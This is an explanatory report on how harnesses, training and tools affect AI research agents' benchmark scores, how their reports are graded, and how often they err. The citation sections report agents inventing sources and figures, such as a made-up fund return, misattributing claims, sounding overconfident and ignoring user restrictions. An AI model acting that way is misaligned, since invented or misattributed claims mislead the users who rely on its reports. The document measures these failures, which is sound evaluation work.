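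Upgrading to a newer model raised the score less than changing the harness did. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes ARC Prize scores for GPT-6.2 Astra of 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the one adapted to OpenAI's models. The upgrade therefore added 7.6 points with the standard harness, while keeping the reasoning had added about 37 to the older model's score.

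Comparisons between companies can be misleading when their models are tested in different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table puts GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% beside 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and a footnote mentions changed settings only for GPT-6 Astra. It is probably fairer to compare GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is still a large lead.

Search agents face a related memory problem, because a long run fills the context window with old pages and abandoned ideas. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) handle this crudely by having the harness delete the whole search history when the window is nearly full. The model then starts again from the question. Their paper, *REDSearcher*, lists BrowseComp scores with and without this kind of context management for five downloadable models.

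| Model | Without context management | With it | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6% | 74.9% | 14.3 |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 56.6% | 73.1% | 16.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.0% | 66.6% | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | 67.6% | 16.2 |
| REDSearcher | 42.1% | 57.4% | 15.3 |

Discarding information helps here, although keeping it helped on ARC-AGI-3. The rules a model discovers in a game remain useful, but material from a failed search may be mostly clutter. Starting again also gives the model a fresh attempt and more total tokens, so these gains of around 15 points come from extra computing as well as better use of memory.

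### The same tools with different models

These experiments all keep the model fixed. The reverse experiment gives similar tools to different models. BrowseComp's history is a rough version of it, and shows that a browser alone was not enough to do well on the test. When OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025, GPT-4o with browsing solved almost none of the questions, while deep research solved 51.5%.

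The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research Skills*, the question writers used GPT-4o with browsing to filter out easier questions, so it was almost guaranteed to score near zero. They also used an early version of deep research as a filter, but the finished product still solved half of the questions. Deep research also had a different harness and much more time, so the two products differed in more than their models.

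Scores rose quickly after that, and not only for specialised products. In Chu and colleagues' table, o3 scores 49.7%, almost as much as deep research, and GPT-5.2 scores 65.8%. By the second half of 2026, OpenAI was reporting 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra. General skill doesn't guarantee a high score, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of Google's strongest models in 2025, but its deep research mode scored only 7.6%.

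BrowseComp-Plus allows a stricter comparison. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-5 scored 55.9% and Search-R1 scored 3.9%. With a better retriever, Search-R1 reached 10.4%, still far below GPT-5's score with BM25. On this test, changing the model made much more difference than changing the retriever. Search-R1's training in search did not help much either. It scored about the same as Qwen3-32B and, despite that training, made fewer than two searches per question.

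*Seer* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3.5 the same two tools, one for searching and one for visiting pages. A large model extracted the relevant passages from the pages for all five, so even the smallest agent had help reading them.

| Model size (parameters) | 200 BrowseComp questions | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| 9 billion | 2.5% | 22.3% |
| 35 billion | 22.0% | 57.3% |
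| 122 billion | 31.5% | 67.0% |
| 397 billion | 34.5% | 68.9% |

The small models had everything they needed to look up the answers but hardly ever found them. Success rose most sharply between 9 and 35 billion parameters. The 35-billion-parameter model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rise isn't simply a result of more computing per token. The model's larger store of knowledge may help it guess where to look.

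Comparing models in the same harness isn't always fair, however. A Princeton leaderboard page, *HF Open Deep Research*, lists GAIA scores for 11 models in Hugging Face's harness, some of them at two settings. The scores range from 19.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8% for GPT-5, but the order in between is strange. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6%, while its successor, Opus 4.1, scored only 28.5%. At its high setting, the smaller o4-mini beat o3 by 23 points. Chu and colleagues list o3 at 70.5% on GAIA, more than twice its 32.7% in this harness. Differences in reasoning effort or question selection might explain part of that gap, but some models were probably badly matched to the harness. A model that scores low with tools may therefore be bad at using tools in general, or only at using these tools in this format.

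### Training a small model to search

The most direct way to measure what training adds is to train a model that fails with tools, then retest it with the same tools. Chu and colleagues come close to doing this. Qwen3-VL, a downloadable model with 30 billion parameters that can also read images, scored 0.2% on BrowseComp with their search tools. A version with 235 billion parameters scored 0.3%, so size alone didn't help. Their own 30-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% after training.

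The training needs hard questions with known answers, and the team generates them automatically. A program links facts from Wikipedia and other sources into a web of relationships, chooses one item as the answer, and has a language model write a question around it. The best questions have clues that depend on one another. In one example, the agent must name the 1990 gangster film whose director cast his own daughter as the main character's daughter. It has to consider the film, the director and the actress together, because no single clue settles the answer. Some questions replace a place name with a description, such as a city two hours' drive west of another, so that the agent has to use a map tool.

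The team then discards any question that a model can answer without tools, because such questions would reward memory, and keeps each remaining question only if a strong search agent solves it at least once. People given 30 minutes per question solved 47%.

Training has three stages. In the first, which the team calls mid-training, the model practises skills separately, such as picking useful facts out of irrelevant pages, planning a search, and responding to simulated tools. It then learns to imitate recorded searches that ended in a correct answer. Finally, in reinforcement learning, it runs its own searches and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

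Most of the improvement from training seems to have come from imitation. The version that can read images had already reached 30.1% on BrowseComp before reinforcement learning, which added only 1.1 points. A separate text-only model scored 34.7% with imitation but no mid-training, and mid-training raised this to 40.4%. Reinforcement learning added another 2.7 points in a later comparison. The text-only model gained 15.3 points when the harness cleared its history, more than it gained from either mid-training or reinforcement learning.

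Reinforcement learning also cut the text-only agent's average number of tool calls from about 101 to 90 per question, while its scores rose. The finding that more searching gives better results holds for a given model, but a better-trained model can need fewer searches.

Mid-training, which was specific to searching, improved the text-only model's results on BrowseComp and a Chinese version of it, but its score on Humanity's Last Exam fell from 32.3% to 31.3%. Learning to search persistently does little to help on an exam where many questions depend on expert reasoning.

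It is harder to tell whether this training unlocked an existing skill or taught a new one. For questions with images, the team used only successful searches recorded from the 235-billion-parameter model, which itself did very poorly on BrowseComp. If these examples were enough to teach the smaller model, the larger one must already have searched well occasionally, and the training made a rare behaviour common. This would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that training made solutions in mathematics more reliable. But the smaller model may also have learned from other material, and we can't tell from its BrowseComp results which examples mattered.

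Chu and colleagues also ran their text-only agent and several rivals with the tools switched off. Their agent scored lowest without tools and improved substantially with them, while some rivals answered a fair share of the questions from memory. The team argues that the gain from tools therefore measures search skill better than the final score does. This is reasonable for BrowseComp, where memorised answers are a problem. But the gain may overstate their own model's search skill if training on questions that require tools left it unused to answering without them, as seems to have happened to Bai and colleagues' maths model.

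### Finding evidence and using it

The two kinds of experiment suggest that a tool's value depends on the model's skill in using it. BrowseComp-Plus can show which skill is missing. Chen and colleagues gave two models all the evidence documents directly, so the models didn't have to search for them. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%. Both models had lacked most of the information they needed, and they could use it once they had it.

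GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% and Qwen3-32B 10.4% when they had to search for the evidence themselves with the better retriever. Qwen3-32B did nearly nine-tenths as well as GPT-4.1 when both were given the evidence, but less than a third as well when they had to find it. The main reason is that Qwen3-32B averaged fewer than one search per question, despite instructions to use the tool, while GPT-4.1 averaged almost nine.

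An additional tool widened the gap between GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues let both models open whole documents instead of seeing only the first 512 tokens. GPT-4.1 opened about two documents per question and gained 8 points, while Qwen3-32B opened about one for every four questions and gained just over 1 point.

The results for the two retrievers follow the same pattern when measured by the share of errors removed. The better retriever removed 7% of the errors made by the two weakest models, about a quarter of those made by GPT-4.1 and the two Claude models, and around 30% of those made by o3 and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception at 12%, and it made fewer searches than any other commercial model. The gain in percentage points, though, doesn't simply grow with the strength of the model. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models gained more than GPT-5 because they could use the better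 results and had more questions left to get right.

A harness can supply some of the missing judgement. Zhou and colleagues added two helper models to their agents. Before each step, the agent proposes several actions, one helper predicts what each would return, and the other estimates how likely that result is to lead to a correct answer. The harness carries out only the chosen action. With up to 32 proposals per step, the 4-billion-parameter model's GAIA score rose from 13.6% to 41.7%, while the 397-billion-parameter model gained only 4 points. On the harder BrowseComp questions, the small model reached only 7%.

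The helpers had been trained on a large set of real searches, and the improvement depended on that training. When the 4-billion model had to predict and judge its own actions in a similar scheme, it averaged 8.0% over five tests, slightly below the 8.3% it achieved with no guidance. With the trained helpers and only four proposals per step, it averaged 18.8%. Although the small model's weights did not change, much of the skill behind the improvement came from the helpers.

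## How experts and scoring guides grade the reports

The tests discussed so far have short answers, but people usually ask a research agent for a report. An agent that can track down a forgotten television series may still write a poor market analysis. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) also describes scores on short-answer browsing tests as largely saturated, which leaves little room to measure improvement. Scores for whole reports are lower and depend more on how the reports are graded.

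### OpenAI's expert tasks

When OpenAI launched deep research in February 2025, it also reported results on an internal set of expert-level tasks from several fields. Specialists judged that the agent had automated hours of difficult work, and one published example lists four hours saved.

Most attempts failed, however. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research aims to compress hours of online research into minutes*, which gives approximate values from OpenAI's charts, the agent passed almost 20% of the tasks with low economic value and around 9% of those with high value. It passed over 20% of the tasks that would take a person one to three hours, and 13 to 14% of the longer ones. Beyond four hours, the pass rate hardly fell as tasks got longer.

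OpenAI concluded that a task's estimated economic value predicts the pass rate better than the number of hours a person would need. This may be because people spend many of those hours collecting and reading material, which an agent does quickly, while the most valuable tasks depend more on judgement. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the criteria for passing, so a failed report could have been useless or could have missed only one requirement.

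### How a rubric turns a report into a score

Reports have no answer key, because two good reports on the same market may choose different companies and sources, and the facts may change from month to month. Specialists also disagree about quality. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had three specialists score the same reports and found that experts agreed on which of two reports was better only 68% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

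A rubric replaces one overall judgement with many small ones. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its rubric with a choice between two fictional subscription plans for someone who can spend $25 a month. The table uses five of the paper's sample items, with invented weights and verdicts.

| The report should... | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| give the monthly fees of both plans | 0.6 | Pass |
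| put Plan A's price at $20 a month on 30 June 2026 | 1.0 | Pass |
| name the official pricing page as the source of that price | 0.5 | Fail |
| explain why the lower fee makes Plan A the better choice on this budget | 0.9 | Fail |
| compare the plans in a table | 0.2 | Pass |

The score is the weight of the items passed divided by the total weight:

(0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2) ÷ 3.2 = 56%

The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks.

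*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds half credit for partly satisfied items and negative weights for items that describe mistakes. If the report above had partly explained its recommendation, it would have gained 0.45 and scored 70%. If it had also made a listed mistake with a weight of −0.5, its score would have fallen to 55%.

LifeSearch has no negative items, so a report can satisfy its whole rubric and still contain false or unsupported statements that no item covers. Even a rubric with penalties covers only the mistakes its writers expected.

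### Grading one report against another

DeepResearch Bench has 100 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English. Du and colleagues based the mix of topics on about 44,000 research requests that people made to a chatbot with search, then had specialists with at least five years' experience propose the tasks.

A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes criteria for each task under four headings: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It then marks the agent's report and a reference report side by side. Du and colleagues added the reference because models gave nearly every report a high mark when they graded it alone. The final score is

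agent's mark ÷ (agent's mark + reference's mark)

so a report as good as the reference scores 50, not 100.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 |
| OpenAI deep research | 47.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.1 |

A score of 48.9 means that Gemini's reports earned about 96% of the reference reports' marks. The reference reports also came from Gemini's own research agent, either an earlier month's version or perhaps the same one. A score near 50 is therefore roughly what one would expect, and it is little evidence of how good either report is, although Sharma and colleagues cite leading systems' scores below 50% as evidence of their limitations. Using a Gemini model as the grader may also have raised Gemini's score.

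The two Gemini rows are more useful because both systems could search and both ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The research agent still scored almost 14 points higher. Its reports earned 96% of the reference's total marks, while the ordinary model's earned 54%. Search alone evidently didn't produce a report like the agent's. The difference could come from extra training, a better harness or many more searches, and some of it must come from the reference, which gives an advantage to reports built the way Gemini's agent builds them.

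### What agents leave out

ResearchRubrics, from Scale AI, uses scoring guides instead of reference reports. Its 101 requests cover subjects from history to consumer purchases. People spent over 2,800 hours writing and reviewing the 2,593 scoring items without help from a model. The writers had strong technical backgrounds and chose fields they knew, but they weren't necessarily specialists in each subject.

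| Agent | With half marks | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% |

The agents answered explicit requests well and wrote clearly. Unstated requirements and synthesis together accounted for 45 to 50% of the failed items. An unstated requirement is something a well-informed reader would expect without asking for it, such as side effects in a report on a medical treatment. Synthesis means drawing an overall conclusion from several studies instead of summarising them one by one.

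Sharma and colleagues call these figures failure rates, but their formula calculates each category's share of all the failures in a task. A category with many items will have a large share even if agents handle it fairly well. Unstated and explicit requirements are the two largest categories, but explicit requirements caused far fewer failures, so agents probably are weaker on unstated ones.

Scores also fell as tasks required more steps that depended on one another. Covering many subjects at once was less of a problem, because an agent can research each one separately, while an early mistake in a chain of reasoning affects everything after it.

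All three agents had similar weaknesses, and Sharma and colleagues argue from this that the failures reflect basic limits of how these systems are built. Three closed products tested in one year can't establish that. The agents may have shared weaknesses because their training was similar, and later models have improved a good deal without any change in their tools.

### Twelve models in one harness

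LifeSearch is the best source on those later models. Its 203 tasks began as requests from hired crowd workers, which specialists turned into research questions in seven areas, including company research, government data and everyday facts. The rubrics contain 4,014 items, about 20 per task. Around 40% of the items name a specific number, event or document, so a vague but plausible report will fail many of them.

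In August 2026, Wang, Jin and colleagues gave 12 models the same harness, with web search, page reading and code execution. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 63.4% and Claude Opus 5 scored 56.1%. All the others were below 50%, down to 34.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Three of the models appeared alongside their predecessors:

| Older → newer model | Score | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 41.9% → 56.1% | 12 → 39 |
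| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 37.1% → 49.2% | 11 → 22 |
| Hy3 → Hy4 Preview | 38.9% → 49.7% | 31 → 40 |

Each model upgrade added 11 to 14 points with the same tools, so the choice of model matters a lot for reports, as it did on BrowseComp. The newer models also worked longer, and the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the longer work.

Differences in effort don't fully explain the differences in score. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each wrote about 49,000 tokens per task, including their reasoning, but scored 7 points apart. Hy3 took 31 steps per task and scored lower than Claude Opus 4.8, which took 12.

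Even GPT-5.6 Sol averaged less than half marks on 41 of the 203 tasks. The agents often covered the general subject but left out a requested figure, date or source. Some used current data when the user had asked for the situation at an earlier date. GPT-5.6 Sol and one other model sometimes stopped to ask the user a question and never wrote a report, because nobody was there to answer. This counts as a failure in the test, but in a real conversation the question might have led to a better report.

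The researchers work at Tencent, which makes the Hy models, so Hy4 Preview's third-place ranking warrants some caution. Competitors' models took the first two places.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026), a newer test, concentrates on coverage. A program builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a rubric item, producing 44,102 items for 144 tasks, or about 300 per task. The score is the geometric mean of breadth (how many main directions a report covers) and depth (how far it follows each one), so an agent can't score well by doing well on only one. For example, a report with 90% breadth and 40% depth would score 60%. The best of 16 agents reached 57%. The method is easy to extend, but a report could lose marks for omitting a minor fact from Wikipedia and gain none for including an important one that Wikipedia lacks.

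### Research tasks with answers that can be checked

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-based research, grades the findings instead of the prose. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes 89 tasks, about 40% of them from client work. An agent may have to find the original source of a claim, derive a number that no page states, or list every functioning satellite that an accidental high-speed collision has damaged. People worked out the answers beforehand. To keep the searchable pages the same between tests, the company stored thousands of pages for each task and built a search engine that returns only those pages.

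An agent running on o3 did best, scoring 0.51 out of 1 on the live web. Bosse and colleagues estimate that a perfect agent would score about 0.8, because some answers are debatable and the grading contains errors. They believe a capable person with plenty of time would reach that level.

Progress since then has been slower than on many other tests. On FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard, which covers 169 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first with 0.553, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.502, and o3 scored 0.452. GPT-5 did slightly worse at high reasoning effort (0.481) than at low (0.496), so more thinking doesn't reliably help on these tasks. The leaderboard doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models on LifeSearch.

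Claude Opus 4.6 took an estimated three minutes per task, at an estimated cost of 53 cents, while some of the list-making tasks can take a person hours or days.

Bosse and colleagues read the transcripts from 2025 and found that agents tended to stop at the first acceptable answer. When o3 had to find the most reliable version of a statistic, it accepted a poor one, although a much better source was the second search result. Mistakes in deciding whether a finding really answered the question caused perhaps 5 to 10% of the best models' failures. The agents also planned less well than a careful person would. When asked to list certain facilities, o3 checked the ones that turned up in a general search instead of listing the companies likely to own such facilities and searching for each.

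The company also tested commercial products, and ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search beat OpenAI's deep research. Bosse and colleagues suggest that deep research's special training adds little when the question has a clear answer, and that people may prefer it for its longer background explanations. This fits the idea that part of what a research agent adds is a fuller report rather than more accurate findings. But the company ran each product only once on each of 66 tasks, and Gemini's research agent did beat Gemini with ordinary search.

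### How much two runs differ

The same agent can write a good report on one attempt and a weak one on the next, but a test's total score doesn't show this. When Wang, Jin and colleagues ran each agent three times on all their tasks, the totals looked very stable, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

The total score is stable because it averages over 203 tasks. If luck on one task is independent of luck on the others, the standard deviation for a single task is about 14 times (the square root of 203) as large as for the total. Pooled across the 12 agents, the typical standard deviation is 0.9 points for the total, which implies about 12 points for one report. A user who asks the same question twice could easily get one report that scores 45% and another that scores 60%.

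This estimate is rough because there were only three runs per agent, and anything that affects a whole run, such as a search service working poorly that day, would make single reports look more variable than they are. But if the agents of 2025 varied as much, Gemini's 1.3-point lead over OpenAI on ResearchRubrics could disappear in a second run, because that test used one report per request.

### How reliable the graders are

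Checking thousands of items by hand is too expensive, so a language model grades most of these reports. Each team compared its model's grades with grades given by people.

| Test set | What the comparison measured | Model grader and people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearch Bench | Same preference between two reports | 71% | 68% |
| LifeSearch | Same verdict on an item | 84% | 84% before discussion |

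On DeepResearch Bench, the model agreed with the experts slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. But agreement among the experts was a low standard to beat. On 13 of the 50 tasks in the comparison, their scores were so inconsistent that Du and colleagues left those tasks out of some of their analysis.

LifeSearch compares model and human grading on 402 items from 20 reports. The human graders initially disagreed on 65 items and settled them by discussion. The chosen model grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the agreed verdicts 84% of the time. Running it three times and taking the majority verdict gained only 0.1 points, because it made nearly the same mistakes each time. Consistency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning switched off, repeated its verdict on 99% of items but matched the agreed verdicts on 76%.

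If the grader is wrong on 16% of items, equally often on those a report meets and those it misses, a perfect report would score 84%, and a report that deserved 70% would score about 64%, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Gaps between agents would shrink by about a third, but rankings would mostly stay the same. In a separate study of 30 tasks, people ranked seven agents in nearly the same order as their rubric scores. The largest difference was for Hy3, which placed fifth by rubric score and last in the human ranking.

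Sharma and colleagues found that allowing half marks made agreement much worse. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages the grader's accuracy across the possible verdicts, counting each verdict equally, and has a maximum of 1. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with pass or fail grading and 0.53 to 0.57 with half marks. Adding short examples to the items improved it slightly. Having a model rewrite the items in more detail lowered it by about 0.2, which is a reason to be careful with rubrics that models write or expand.

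Longer reports tend to score higher. On ResearchRubrics, the correlation between length and score was 0.24 to 0.28 for Gemini and OpenAI, so length accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in each agent's scores. Across the 12 models on LifeSearch, the rank correlation was 0.60, although Hy4 Preview beat two models that wrote longer reports. The correlation isn't necessarily a sign of bias, because a longer report has room for more of the required facts. Sharma and colleagues point out that separating bias from the effect of added facts would require reports that differ in length but contain the same information. Until somebody tests this, it remains possible that an agent may gain marks by including everything it finds, which makes its reports take longer to read.

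### Reports with and without tools

DeepResearch Bench, ResearchRubrics and LifeSearch don't show how much tools improve reports, because every system in their published results could search. A tester could measure this most easily with LifeSearch, which uses the same harness for every model, by switching the tools off. Tools would probably raise scores a lot on the 40% of items that name specific facts, but might raise them little on items about reasoning and structure. Scoring the two groups separately would show whether search improves the argument or only supplies the facts.

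Bosse and colleagues ran their models without tools, but on short findings instead of reports. The models were practically unable to derive the required numbers or gather the evidence. But when they had to estimate the probability that a claim was true, their scores averaged 0.61 without tools and 0.62 with live search.

The scoring rule is partly responsible for that near-tie, which doesn't necessarily mean that search is useless for judging claims. The rule divides an answer's distance from the human analysts' estimate by the largest distance possible, then subtracts the result from 1. A model that always replied "50%" would get at least 0.5 on every claim, and more whenever the analysts were unsure. If they put a claim at 80%, the reply would earn 0.63. Average scores of 0.61 and 0.62 may therefore be little better than always answering "50%", and the test rewards knowledge too little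 to measure how much of it search adds.

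## Errors of fact and citation

Scoring guides can miss false statements, so several teams have checked each statement in agents' reports against the source cited for it. Their results matter for judging what tools add to a model, because links to sources are a large part of what a research agent offers over a chatbot that answers from memory.

### Six kinds of error

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different faults, and a tool may reduce one without affecting another.

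- *An invented source.* The Tow Center for Digital Journalism found search tools making up links to news stories, as it reported in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025).
- *A real source that doesn't support the statement.* Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, give the example of a model claiming that the questions in SimpleQA cover time-sensitive knowledge. The model cited the right paper, but SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.
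- *A true statement credited to the wrong page.* In the Olympic example, an agent might correctly report that one wrestling event has two gold medallists but link to a page about sailing.
- *A correct summary of an unreliable page.* An agent could copy the medal table accurately from a page last updated in 2012 and miss the later doping disqualifications.
- *An omission.* Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, describe a job search that ignores the user's request for full-time work.
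- *Misplaced confidence.* According to The Decoder's *AI research agents would rather make up facts*, one system claimed that an investment fund had returned exactly 30.2% a year for 20 years. Such figures aren't public, so the system probably made the number up.

Readers can usually spot an invented source by clicking the link. Finding an unsupported or wrongly credited statement takes longer because they have to read the page. A report with 100% citation accuracy can still mislead if it omits relevant information or cites unreliable pages.

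### Does search reduce errors in the same model?

The simplest test is to compare a model's error rates with browsing on and off. OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 system card and published the results in two charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. It used prompts from two benchmarks, LongFact for long answers about concepts and objects, and FActScore for biographies.

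| Test | o3, off → on | Share of errors removed | GPT-5 Thinking, off → on | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9% → 4.5% | 24% | 1.1% → 0.7% | 36% |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9% → 5.1% | 35% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 43% |
| FActScore | 24.2% → 5.7% | 76% | 3.7% → 1.0% | 73% |

Browsing lowered the error rate in every pair, and by far the most on biographies, probably because a model stores few details about less famous people. The choice of model mattered even more, since GPT-5 Thinking made fewer errors without browsing than o3 made with it on all three tests.

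These tests mostly cover well-documented subjects. Fan and colleagues chose harder ones: legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, and the model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judging model then fetches the source, including PDF files, and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge looks for packages and functions that don't exist, and counts the whole response as an error if it finds one.

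| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

With search, Opus 4.5 made about half as many errors and GPT-5.2 made 29% fewer. The two small increases could easily be due to chance. The error rates are much higher than OpenAI's partly because the questions are more obscure, and partly because a true claim counts as an error if the cited source doesn't support it. This standard is especially hard to meet without search, because the model has to cite from memory.

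In the results for research papers, search cut the share of claims with a missing or wrong reference by about four-fifths for both models, from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the source did not support fell much less for GPT-5.2 (from 73.8% to 51.6%) than for Opus 4.5 (from 83.9% to 29.5%). Search helps both models find real documents, but they can still misreport what those documents say.

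Some of GPT-5.2's remaining errors may come from its tools. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and that GPT retrieved research papers more often than Claude, which relied more on encyclopedic pages. With only a paper's title and summary, a model has to guess the details, so a tool that could open PDFs might remove errors that look like a weakness in the model.

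OpenAI published results for deep research on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Deep research answered 86% correctly, against 55% for o1 and 50% for GPT-4o. Its hallucination rate was 13%, against 20% for o1 and 30% for GPT-4o. OpenAI found that the 13% figure overstated the agent's hallucinations because parts of the answer key were out of date. For instance, the agent might correctly name more of a well-known person's children than the key listed. Because the published results compare deep research only with models that differ in more than browsing, they don't show how much browsing contributed.

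### Audits of quick search tools

A quick search product runs a few searches and answers in seconds. Its error rates are weak evidence of how often an agent that reads for twenty minutes makes errors, although news reports often treat the two as the same.

The Tow Center tested eight quick search tools in March 2025, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini. It picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The task was not hard, because the testers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in its first three results.

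Columbia Journalism Review describes a test of whether AI tools can trace a quotation to its source. When the tools could not identify an article, they rarely declined to answer and instead gave wrong or speculative answers. Paid versions gave confident wrong answers more often than free ones. Some tools linked to copies of a story on other sites, even when the original publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company. The test is a good measure of attribution, but that is a narrow skill, and the results don't show how often the tools get facts wrong in general.

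*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited quick search tools and research agents with the same 303 questions. Of these, 168 were on debated issues, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. A model split each answer into statements and recorded which sources each statement cited and which sources supported it. Citation accuracy is the share of citations in which the cited source supports the statement.

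A report might make three statements and cite two sources, A and B. The first statement correctly cites A. The second cites A, but only B supports it. The third cites B, but neither source supports it. One of the three citations is accurate, so citation accuracy is 33%. One of the three statements has no support in either source, so 33% of the statements are unsupported. An audit should report both percentages because the second statement lowers citation accuracy but doesn't count as unsupported.

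The quick search modes of You.com, Bing and Perplexity had citation accuracy of 40% to 68%, and 23% to 47% of their relevant statements had no support in any listed source.

### Audits of research agents

The DeepTRACE results for research agents date from August 2025. The first row shows GPT-5 with ordinary search for comparison. The number of citations is a rough estimate made by multiplying two published averages.

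| System | Citations per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 14 | 31% | 59% |
| GPT-5 deep research | 198 | 79% | 13% |
| You.com deep research | 42 | 72% | 75% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 11 | 62% | 90% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 6 | 58% | 98% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 5 | 50% | 54% |

OpenAI's research agent was far more reliable than the company's quick search by both measures, but it also wrote much more, so its reports contained more errors for a user to correct. A typical report had 198 citations, of which about 41 were wrong (79% accuracy), compared with about 10 wrong citations in a quick answer.

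The highest rates of unsupported statements are hard to believe. Perplexity's reports had about 30 statements each, and the audit counted around seven of them as relevant to the question. If 98% of the relevant statements had no support, only about one report in six would contain a supported relevant statement. Yet the same reports averaged three to four accurate citations. Nearly all of these would have to belong to statements that the audit judged irrelevant, which seems unlikely. Copilot's figures conflict in a similar way. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the results table but 40.3% in the text.

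The judging model also adds uncertainty because its judgments of whether a source supports a statement correlated only moderately with human judgments (0.62). The large difference between OpenAI's two products probably reflects a real improvement, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also measured confidence on the debated questions. They called an answer overconfident if it presented only one side in the most confident tone. Perplexity's quick search gave one-sided answers to over 83% of these questions and nearly always sounded very confident. Its research agent was one-sided on 63% but overconfident on only 6%. Most of the research agents' answers were still one-sided, but every agent was overconfident on less than 20% of the questions. More searching seems to have made their tone more cautious.

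Zhan and colleagues examined the whole research process instead of only the report. They reconstructed each agent's plans, searches and intermediate summaries from what the product showed on screen, then checked every claim against the pages the agent had retrieved. A claim counts as invented if none of those pages supports it, and as misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does.

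| Agent | Invented claims | Misattributed claims | User's restrictions neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

For four of the six agents, invented and misattributed claims together make up 22% or 23% of the total, but the mix varies. OpenAI's agent invented more claims than Perplexity's but credited its claims to the right page more often. It also followed the user's restrictions far better than the others. Anyone choosing an agent by a single error rate would miss these differences.

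The rates are higher than an ordinary user should expect, because Zhan and colleagues had two other agents try a large pool of questions and kept the 75 that caused the most errors. They then added 25 unanswerable questions, which they made by changing a detail, such as a date, in solvable ones.

*Citation theatre*, an article on checking agents' sources, reports that Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch found in April 2026 that 3 to 13% of the links from commercial models and research agents were invented, and that 5 to 18% did not open. Fan and colleagues found a similar rate of missing or wrong references, 6 to 7%, with search on.

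### How the agents of late 2026 compare

The largest recent audit, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (November 2026), covers 77,272 claims in investment memos by four agents, with 360 memos from each.

| Agent | Verified | Partly verified | Unverified | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
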